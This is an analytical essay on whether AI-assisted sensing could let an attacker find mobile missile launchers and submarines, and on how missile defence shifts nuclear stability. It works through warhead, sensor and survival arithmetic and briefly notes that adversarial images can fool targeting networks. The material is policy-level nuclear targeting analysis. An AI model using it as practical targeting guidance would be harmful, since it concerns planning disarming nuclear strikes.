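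AI helps most in the middle of the chain, where there is more data than people can handle. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could combine all the satellite data very reliably and get it to the people who need it in time to act. Software can help with both tasks. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US military research effort to train algorithms to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile.

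### How much of the time can satellites watch?

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

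Satellite imaging also involves a trade-off between sharpness and frequency. The American company Planet has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the whole Earth every day, but each pixel covers 4 metres, so a truck 20 metres long would be only about five pixels from end to end. Planet's 21 sharper satellites have half-metre pixels and can revisit a chosen place about six times a day. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, says some companies take half-metre images of the entire globe every day. Even if that is right, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be hundreds of kilometres away before the next picture.

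An attacker would need radar, which works at night and through clouds. Radar satellites can search for launchers in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna and produces detailed images of the ground. Moving-target radar detects moving vehicles by the small change their speed causes in the echo's frequency. This is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more. A launcher can also evade this method by parking.

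In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 large radar satellites designed to track mobile launchers. The fleet would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles no more than 67 per cent of the time. Raising the imaging figure to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each extra one.

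Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 by the time of the 2024 review, at $5 million to $10 million each, and they can show details as small as 25 centimetres. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these small satellites survey the ground about 100 times more slowly than the ones in the 2007 study. By those figures, 100 small satellites would cost between $500 million and $1 billion and survey about as much ground as a single large one costing $1 billion. The saving per square kilometre is modest. The larger benefit is much shorter gaps between passes, because the owner can spread 100 satellites around the globe.

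The forum post *AI and ISR* relays a claim that a "moderately sized" constellation of radar satellites could watch most of the likely launcher areas almost continuously. Fetter and Sankaran think it would take hundreds or thousands of small satellites to watch the Earth's surface persistently. The post's claim is more plausible for North Korea than for Russia or China, because each satellite would have much less ground to scan per pass. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence*, the United States and China are investing heavily in low-orbit fleets in which radar satellites watch broad areas and camera satellites take a closer look. Such a fleet would greatly improve detection, but its owners would still need to know how often it lost track of a launcher trying to evade it, and governments don't publish those figures.

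### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

Suppose that 100 launchers share the roads with a million other heavy vehicles. Software examines images of all the vehicles, recognizes 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It finds 95 launchers and raises 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct, and an attacker who trusted them would aim most of the warheads at other vehicles.

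Fetter and Sankaran give an example that is harder for the attacker, in which an error rate of only 0.01 per cent produces about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, rather than the 10,000 in the example above. This ratio depends on the country and on how much of it the attacker has to search. North Korea has far fewer trucks than China, and an attacker who knows roughly where a launcher is can ignore vehicles elsewhere.

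A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If the two sensors have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, and the attacker counts only vehicles that both flag, the totals fall to about 90 launchers and one false alarm. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a truck with the size and shape of a launcher will resemble one on both radar and camera images. If the second sensor rules out only 90 per cent of the false alarms, 100 remain, or slightly more than one for each launcher found. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the number of missed launchers from five to about ten. The attacker can relax the rule to catch more launchers, but will then have to strike more ordinary trucks.

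An attacker may find it easier to watch the gates of known garrisons and follow the launchers as they come out. This avoids searching a million vehicles, but the attacker has to keep each launcher in view. If one disappears into a tunnel or heavy traffic, the attacker has to search for it nearby.

All of these calculations depend on the attacker knowing the software's error rates. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle, then tested it on data from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Fetter and Sankaran report that the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 per cent. News of the test appeared in 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current software. The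 false confidence is harder to dismiss, because a rival may never practise all its methods of hiding in peacetime, leaving the attacker without a realistic test.

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile-defence system failed at first because incoming missiles broke up and produced unexpected debris. Engineers needed eleven software changes to make it work. They had time to make these changes because the war lasted weeks, but a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power has to work the first time.

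### Thirty minutes on the road

Even after an attacker correctly identifies a launcher, it can drive away while the attacker's missile is in flight. If the launcher travels at 40 km/h and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position. If one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within 4 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 30 warheads to cover the whole area. The area is (20/4)², or 25, times what one warhead covers, and the circles must overlap to avoid leaving gaps. But if the attacker can correct the aim point until the last few minutes, one warhead is enough, since the launcher needs six minutes to drive 4 kilometres.

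The speed and the radius are both assumptions, but the results are close to published estimates. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) describes a RAND model in which a submarine-launched missile has a ten-minute flight, and covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. The method used here gives about three for the same flight time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that attacking a launcher confined to a single road would take several to a dozen warheads, and that attacking one that can choose between roads or drive off them would take at least several dozen. In the example here, a launcher on a single road could be anywhere along a 40-kilometre stretch, and each warhead covers 8 kilometres, so five would be enough. These comparisons are only a loose check, because a slower launcher and a weaker warhead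 could give the same totals.

At 25 warheads for each of 100 launchers, the attacker needs 2,500. Before it expired, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each.

AI can reduce this number by shortening the delay before launch. If analysts need an hour to recognize the launcher and pass on its location, it will have 90 minutes to drive, and covering the area will take 225 warheads. If software reduces the hour to five minutes, the total falls to about 34. But even instant analysis cannot bring it below 25, because the missile still takes half an hour to arrive. To reduce the total further, the attacker has to predict where the launcher will go. Correctly predicting the road would reduce it to five, but a crew that chose its route at random would defeat this kind of prediction. American planners tried a similar approach against Soviet launchers in the Cold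 War, combining area bombardment with intelligence about how the Soviet Union usually moved its missiles. In the late 1980s, a research project used the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bombers.

Correcting a missile's aim after launch is also difficult. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information in flight because it fears an enemy would interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads cannot manoeuvre once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight. If the United States added receivers but kept the same warheads, the last useful correction on a 30-minute flight would come 20 minutes before impact, and destroying each launcher would still take about 11 warheads. To reduce that number much, it would need new missiles as well as better software.

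The attacker can also fire from closer. In the RAND model, accurate cruise missiles with nuclear warheads need only one or two shots per launcher when fired from nearby, and conventional weapons become realistic at flight times of a few minutes. Getting that close would be difficult against most of Russia or China, where cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach launchers in the interior. North Korea is small and has coasts on both sides, so its launchers are much more exposed.

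### What if a few launchers survive?

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). With a 99 per cent chance against each launcher, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all rises to 37 per cent. The attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. Five surviving missiles could destroy five cities, so an attack that destroyed 95 of the 100 launchers could still be a catastrophe for the attacker.

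Small forces have much less protection of this kind. If an attacker has the same 95 per cent chance against each of ten launchers, it has a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. Lieber and Press therefore expect technology to affect countries unevenly. They think countries with considerable resources can keep their forces safe, though at some cost, while those that face rich and technically advanced adversaries will find it increasingly hard.

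The 0.6 per cent figure assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others, which may well be false. All the attacks would rely on the same satellites and software, so one good piece of camouflage might save every launcher. Suppose instead that the system has a 95 per cent chance of working against all 100 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of working against none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. An adviser who believed this second version could present a first strike as a reasonable gamble. To find out which version is right, the attacker would need realistic tests against the enemy's launchers, which it cannot carry out.

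The attacker also can't count on a second try. American satellites can locate a nuclear explosion and estimate its size, but this does not show whether a launcher was there. A follow-up missile would take another half hour to arrive, and the crews of the surviving launchers would have no reason to wait for it. If the defender has good warning sensors, the crews might fire before even the first warheads land.

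### AI can help the launchers hide

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that develop in response to each other. Several methods of hiding launchers, such as putting them underground and building decoys, are older than AI. CSIS, a research centre in Washington, describes a site at Sangnam-ni in North Korea with a hardened drive-through facility and probably an underground one further up the valley. If 300 convincing decoys accompany 100 real launchers, the attacker has four times as many targets.

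A real launcher can also be disguised as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran believe that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. Better recognition software would not have helped much, because the images would have shown few differences between them.

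A defender can also interfere with the sensors. Jammers and radar-absorbing materials weaken radar, and crews can avoid radio detection by using landlines or very short transmissions. At workshops that RAND held in 2017, some participants suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network rather than the AI. Shooting down satellites would work poorly if the attacker had hundreds of small ones, because the attacker could replace them quickly. A single Falcon 9 rocket can carry 60 Starlink communication satellites.

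The recognition software can also be fooled. Researchers can make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The same altered image often fools other networks as well, so a country hiding its launchers may not need to know anything about the attacker's software. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this technique. Much of this work uses digital images, which are easy to alter, whereas a missile crew would have to change how a real truck looks to a satellite that might pass at any angle. Experiments with altered road signs suggest that physical deception is possible, but a sign is much easier to control than a missile launcher on a muddy road.

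Geist and Lohn report that participants in their workshops disagreed on this issue. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could enable states to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make fakes while a second learns to detect them. This group thought that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could use the same techniques to keep their launchers hidden. Fetter and Sankaran add that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, and that hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap.

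The hider has at least one advantage, because an attacker must correctly locate almost every launcher at the same time, while the hider needs to protect only a few of them for about an hour. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable and determined adversary should be able to offset the threat. They are less sure that its government would trust these countermeasures enough to do without more nuclear weapons.

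### The danger of a system that may not work

This doubt is central to Geist and Lohn's argument. They contend that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do. A tracking system can therefore be destabilizing even if it never works or its owner never intends to use it. They suggest that a system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that does.

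Suppose one country announces a new fleet of radar satellites and software to analyze their data. Its rival can count the satellites but cannot inspect the software or know how much it improved last month. The rival's planners will probably assume that it works well. In terms of the F/S threshold, they will fear that the other side would now suffer less if it struck first, and is therefore more likely to attack. They may disperse their launchers at the first sign of trouble, adopt launch on warning, or decide to fire while they still can.

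The same suspicion can start an arms race, and a government might build hundreds of extra launchers because of a system that would have failed in a real attack. Lieber and Press make the related argument that countries have to keep improving or enlarging their forces to maintain the same level of deterrence, and that rapid technical change gives them reason to keep several kinds of weapon in case one becomes vulnerable.

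Geist and Lohn think the fear that mobile missiles could be tracked has already influenced Russia. Around 2000, they write, Moscow expected its mobile missiles to keep its forces safe and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in the Sarmat, a new heavy missile for silos, apparently because it had begun to doubt that the mobile missiles would survive. Silos are easy to find, so Geist and Lohn regard this investment as close to a policy of launching during an attack, which leaves leaders little time and raises the risk of a mistake. Their account of Russian motives is an inference, and Moscow was also worried about American missile defences, which a heavy missile with many warheads can help to overwhelm.

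No sensible leader would start a nuclear war with a 0.6 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon lead anyone to launch a surprise attack on Russia or China. These odds are less reassuring to the governments that own the launchers, because they need only suspect that the system might work to feel threatened, even though an attacker would need to be nearly certain that it does. The odds are also a weaker deterrent in a severe crisis, when a leader who already expects a nuclear attack may prefer to face five missiles rather than 100.

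Another reply is that the ability to find launchers could deter a weak nuclear state from starting or escalating a war, and could save lives if deterrence failed. Lieber and Press, who make this argument, accept that it could also provoke arms races and pre-emptive strikes. They think that whether the benefits outweigh these risks depends on the country and the threats it faces. The case is strongest against North Korea, which has a small territory and a powerful adversary. But the United States cannot easily limit the effect to North Korea. Geist and Lohn note that Russia and China fear that technology developed against a minor nuclear power will eventually threaten their own launchers.

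A country could try to reassure its rivals by revealing what its system cannot do, but that would help them defeat the system. The country might also prefer to leave them worried, because a rival that fears for its missiles may back down in a crisis. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance away from mobile launchers. Attacking missiles would then have to fly further, which would give the launchers more time to move, and the agreement would not require anyone to inspect software. But many of the same cruise missiles and aircraft are also used in conventional war, and the United States would be reluctant to move them away from allies such as South Korea.

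## Finding missile submarines with AI and ocean sensors

Ballistic missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and stops light after a short distance. These nuclear-powered boats are about 170 metres long, can stay submerged for months and can fire missiles from underwater at targets thousands of kilometres away. A country that cannot find its enemy's submarines cannot disarm that enemy, even if it can destroy every silo and airfield, so most strategists consider submarines the most secure second-strike force.

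The "transparent ocean" claim is that sensors and computers will end missile submarines' security from detection. In September 2025 an article from City St George's, a university in London, suggested that by the 2030s sensors might see through the oceans as radar does through the sky, with AI combining signals from ships, aircraft and drones. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans*, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned in their subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". In recent technical assessments, however, Stefanick (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez (*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, 2026) thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

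### Listening for a quiet boat

Sound travels much further through water than light or radio waves do, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, without revealing the listener's position. Its range depends heavily on the submarine's speed. Stefanick reports Chinese estimates from 2021 of the range of American equipment near the Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific. An array towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A much larger array on the seabed would detect a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, which makes them harder to detect. In 2009 a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic.

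Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, in a way that was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that can recognize a sound a quarter as intense doubles the detection range. But background noise can cancel this gain. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade, mostly because of shipping. That is a tenfold increase in intensity, which cuts the range by about two-thirds under the same assumption. The real ocean also bends and absorbs sound, and warming is changing how it does so. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that detection ranges were shrinking in most of the areas studied.

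As in the search for missile trucks, more sensitive software also raises more false alarms. Software that links detections into a submarine's path may then link false ones into the path of a submarine that doesn't exist. Stefanick notes that beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. This is a serious problem for the idea that better AI alone will make the ocean transparent.

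Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. In the Yellow Sea, a 10-kilohertz sonar typically reaches 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. The submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, and may have time to leave. Navies can make escape harder by placing silent receivers away from the transmitter, because the submarine's crew then doesn't know where the receivers are. Software can combine the echoes from several receivers and help reject those from the seabed, but the transmitter still gives away its own position.

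### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a conventional magnetometer can detect a missile submarine well treated to reduce this distortion from a few hundred metres, while Stefanick gives a typical range of about 1 kilometre. Quantum magnetometers can be 1,000 times more sensitive, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so they reach only ten times as far, or a few kilometres. At the theoretical limit of sensitivity, the range might be 10 kilometres. Natural changes in the Earth's field are far larger than the signal. Software can remove some of them by comparing readings from several sensors, but Fetter and Sankaran doubt that it can easily remove enough. A submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

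Other local signals are even harder to use. Sensors can detect a submarine's electric field only within tens of metres, and its gravity within a few hundred metres at best. Quantum technology may help submarines more than their hunters. Fetter and Sankaran expect quantum navigation to become practical within 10 to 20 years, which would let crews keep track of their position for longer without a satellite signal.

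Radar satellites can look for the faint disturbance that a submarine's wake causes at the sea surface. Chinese simulations suggest that detection is possible in the right conditions, but the chances fall sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. AI could search the images for these patterns, but Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find slow, deep submarines with few false alarms.

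Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, currently reaches about 200 metres below the surface at most, and clouds block it. Using it from a satellite would also take a lot of power. The satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire roughly 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times. At 1 joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Any other object 10 metres across would still cause a false alarm.

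### Following a submarine from port

A navy can avoid searching the ocean by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later said that the navy could "do a body count" and knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Submarines are therefore not inherently safe, but the Soviet boats were noisy enough to follow, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

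Cheap underwater drones could in theory replace the attack submarines that follow missile submarines. AI could steer the drones around reefs and fishing nets and help them follow a missile submarine by sound. But passive sonar gives mainly the direction of a sound, so a drone must manoeuvre to work out the distance, which takes speed and energy. One Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 km/h or 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h. It would run out of energy after about 29 hours at the higher speed or 12 days at the lower one.

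Drones could take turns tracking a submarine, but nobody would know in advance where the next one should wait. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres. Spacing them that far apart across 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 drones. Doubling the signalling range would cut the number to 25,000, but the submarine would be more likely to hear the signals. The US military research agency DARPA has worked on drones that could help track submarines, but Fetter and Sankaran say their operational use remains unproven.

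### How many sensors would it take to cover an ocean?

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of targets in Russia. A sensor with a detection radius of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres (π × 5²), so covering the whole area continuously would take at least 3.8 million sensors. The table repeats the calculation for other radii and for Russian and Chinese missile submarines, using Stefanick's figure of roughly 3 million square kilometres for each country's patrol area.

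| Detection radius | Sensors for 300 million km² | Sensors for 3 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 95 million | 950,000 |
| 5 km | 3.8 million | 38,000 |
| 10 km | 950,000 | 9,500 |
| 50 km | 38,000 | 380 |
| 100 km | 9,500 | 95 |

Doubling each sensor's detection radius cuts the number of sensors needed to a quarter. Covering the area without gaps would take at least a fifth more sensors than these figures, because the circles have to overlap.

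Fewer sensors are needed if they move and the searcher accepts long gaps between visits. With the same 5-kilometre radius, Fetter and Sankaran estimate that scanning the American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, operating continuously. They compare these figures to the number of commercial aircraft in flight and ships at sea at any moment. A moving sensor sweeps a strip of water, so doubling its radius only halves the number needed.

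The strongest argument that such numbers might become affordable is that AI could lower manufacturing costs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) forecasts that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. At that price, 3.8 million sensors would cost as much as 380,000 do now. This forecast is speculative, and a rival with similar AI could also build cheaper decoys.

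### Why one sighting is not enough

If a sensor detects a submarine moving at 10 km/h, a day later the submarine could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. But it would travel only 5 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, compared with 20 for a truck at 40 km/h. The submarine would therefore be in great danger if an attacker knew its current position. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would need to know the position of every submarine at sea at the same moment.

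Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of ocean. He makes the task unrealistically easy by assuming that the attack submarines detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, meet no resistance and know which fifth of the area each target is in. If the targets stay still, the search takes 63 days. If they move, it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of having found all five by then is only 77 per cent if the searches are independent, and the attack submarines would have to follow the first ones they found until they located the last.

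Some Chinese claims are far more optimistic about finding submarines. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, discuss articles, possibly approved by the Chinese state, according to which an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. They reply that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds, Asia Times reports. The system's developers hope that later versions will work with swarms of drones and learn to defeat new methods of evasion, according to DW.

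### Protected waters and broken networks

Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in bastions, areas near home that their ships, aircraft and mines can protect. Covering these waters would take only a hundredth as many sensors as covering the American patrol area. But a foreign navy would have to install and maintain the sensors where the defender is strongest, and its attack submarines would be at risk. If the defender's sensors find an intruder at three times the rate at which the intruder finds missile submarines, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of finding the intruder first.

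The defender can also create false targets. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, can imitate a submarine. A simple recording of a submarine may be enough in shallow water, because distant sound loses the high frequencies that would help a listener spot the fake.

A sensor network also depends on its communications. Someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network in 2021, and Stefanick notes that Russia has developed special means of disrupting such systems. Cutting cables in a crisis would help hide submarines, but the other side might take it for the start of an attack.

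Longer-range missiles enlarge the area where a submarine can hide. Including land, the region within 5,000 kilometres of a single target covers about 75 million square kilometres, and the region within 10,000 kilometres covers about 255 million. A submarine with such missiles can also stay in a bastion and still reach a distant enemy.

New ocean sensors may protect a country's own missile submarines before they threaten an adversary's. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a sensor network from the seabed to space across the western Pacific, under a strategy called Transparent Ocean. The network could make the western Pacific much more dangerous for American attack submarines, but American missile submarines can hide in the rest of the Pacific and in the Atlantic. Stefanick argues that sensors are generally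 easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. On this view, the network would make China's second-strike force safer without doing much to endanger the American one.

Bastions create a different danger in a conventional war. An American submarine hunting Chinese attack submarines could threaten the missile submarines nearby, even if Washington did not intend to disarm China. Chinese leaders would see their retaliatory force shrinking and might not believe the losses were accidental. Stefanick cites the China specialist David Logan's recommendation that the United States consider limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines, even if this somewhat reduced its conventional advantage.

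### Which navies have the most to lose?

The United States is the least exposed because it has many very quiet boats and an enormous patrol area. Russia's newest boats may be nearly as quiet as American ones. Public evidence on China's boats is older and less consistent. In 2009, US naval intelligence rated China's main missile submarine easier to detect than a Russian class from the Cold War. But in 2018, a retired US naval intelligence officer testified that the United States could not count on finding Chinese boats in a crisis.

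Britain and France depend on much smaller fleets and may have only one missile submarine each on patrol. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of tracking any given boat at a chosen moment, again assuming independence, its chance of tracking every boat on patrol is 20 per cent for one boat, 4 per cent for two and 0.03 per cent for five. A modest improvement in AI and sonar that hardly affects the American fleet could therefore matter a great deal to a small one. Each country also has a single base for these submarines, so a rival knows where to wait for them, although the waters there are well guarded. These figures illustrate the danger to Britain and France rather than estimate it, because Stefanick assesses only the American, Russian and Chinese fleets. Either government could reduce the risk by sending a second boat to sea in a crisis, if it had one ready.

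## Missile defence, larger arsenals and the survival of mutual vulnerability

A missile that survives a first strike must still reach its target. An attacker with good interceptors could tolerate missing a few missile trucks or submarines, because it could try to shoot down whatever they fired. Missile defence therefore affects strategic stability in the narrow sense, both in crises and in arms races. The largest current programme is Golden Dome, the shield Donald Trump ordered in January 2025.

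### What the United States plans to build

The United States already has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can hit the warheads of intercontinental missiles in midcourse, the long coast through space after the rocket has burned out. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. Trump ordered a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country, including Russia and China.

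The main new element is a fleet of interceptors in low orbit. They would hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engine is still burning and before it has released warheads or decoys. But each satellite spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so the fleet must be very large. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of a hypothetical version of the whole shield. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that this version would have 7,800 interceptors in orbit and could engage only 10 targets at once.

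Officials have used the name Golden Dome for very different shields. The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes* reports Trump's promises of May 2025, and El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports the more modest plans of General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme.

| Source | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | "Close to 100%" against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, within three years |
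| Guetlein, 2026 | $185 billion | By 2028, against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a rogue state; the full system by 2035 |
| CBO's hypothetical version, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | Much better than existing defences, but unable to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack |

Guetlein responded to the higher estimate by saying CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". He may be right, because the orbiting interceptors account for about 60 per cent of CBO's total and he has not committed to them. Twelve companies are working on prototypes under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, but Guetlein told lawmakers the interceptors would not go into production unless the country could afford them, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

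Officials expect AI to help mainly with command and control. In La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, a senior officer at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, calls for an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, and the Pentagon's head of research says the open design should make AI easier to add. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior commanders also see a key role for AI in command and control. Speed matters most in the first minutes of a missile's flight, when the network has to match interceptors to targets before the engines burn out.

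Midcourse defence poses a harder problem, telling warheads from decoys, which engineers call discrimination. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so a balloon decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead for most of the flight. Software can look for small differences in heat, movement and radar echoes, but the attacker can design decoys to reduce them. The officials' remarks are about fast decisions and are not evidence that AI can tell a warhead from a good decoy.

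By November 2026 the programme had tested its command-and-control system several times. Its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the system had "passed with flying colors", but few details of the tests are public, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Congress had provided nearly $25 billion the year before. The administration wanted another $17.1 billion from a special budget bill that might not pass, and a Senate committee proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary spending instead. Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

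### Why a weak shield can matter after a first strike

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 500 warheads and an enemy's first strike destroys 90 per cent of them. If the enemy's missile defences stop 80 per cent of the 50 that survive, 10 get through. To get 50 through, the country would need 250 surviving warheads, so it would have to start with 2,500.

This calculation assumes that the shield stops the same share of any attack, but real shields run out of interceptors. Suppose instead that the enemy can stop at most 40 warheads. If the country fires all 500 of its warheads, the shield stops 8 per cent and 460 get through. If an enemy first strike leaves it only 50 to fire, the shield stops 80 per cent and 10 get through, as before. The enemy would therefore get almost no protection from the shield unless it struck first.

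The same pattern holds for CBO's orbiting interceptors. Suppose the country's 500 warheads sit on 100 missiles, five to a missile. A fleet that can engage 10 missiles at once would stop at most 10 of the 100 if they were all launched together, and at least 450 warheads would get through. If a first strike had left only 10 missiles, the fleet could in principle stop all of them. This is the best case for the defence, since some interceptors would miss. Still, Russian and Chinese planners have little reason to be reassured by CBO's finding that the system could not stop a large attack, because the retaliation they have to plan for may be small.

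The F/S threshold depends heavily on the type of shield. Suppose that damage is proportional to the number of warheads that land. Without a shield, the enemy expects 50 warheads to land on it if it strikes first and 500 if it is struck first, so it has reason to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 10 per cent likely. A shield that stops 80 per cent of any attack reduces these numbers to 10 and 100 but leaves the threshold at 10 per cent. A shield that can stop only 40 warheads reduces them to 10 and 460, and the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. On this measure, a small shield that an all-out attack would overwhelm is more dangerous in a crisis than one that stops the same share of any attack.

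That result overstates the danger, because damage does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads. The first 10 warheads to hit large cities would do far more harm than the last 10 of 460, and few leaders would accept the loss of 10 cities to avoid a war that may never come. The result does show how a shield could make better tracking more dangerous. If AI helped the enemy to destroy 95 per cent of the warheads rather than 90, only 25 would survive, and a shield that can stop 40 might stop them all, though neither the tracking nor the shield would be enough alone.

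The threatened country has alternatives to building 2,000 more warheads. The table lists its main choices, assuming the shield stops 80 per cent of the ballistic missile warheads it faces.

| Response | Warheads that get through | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 × 10% × 20% = 10 | Leaders may doubt that 10 are enough |
| Build 2,000 more warheads | 2,500 × 10% × 20% = 50 | The enemy has to plan for five times as many |
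| Hide the force better, so that half survives | 500 × 50% × 20% = 50 | Better sensors may undo the improvement |
| Switch to weapons that the shield cannot stop | 500 × 10% × 100% = 50 | New weapons may be harder to control or to count |
| Launch on warning | 500 × 100% × 20% = 100 | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |

Against a shield that can stop exactly 40 warheads, the country would need 90 surviving warheads to get 50 through, or 900 in all. It would have to build 400 more rather than 2,000. But its planners cannot know how many interceptors will exist in ten years, so they may prepare for the higher number.

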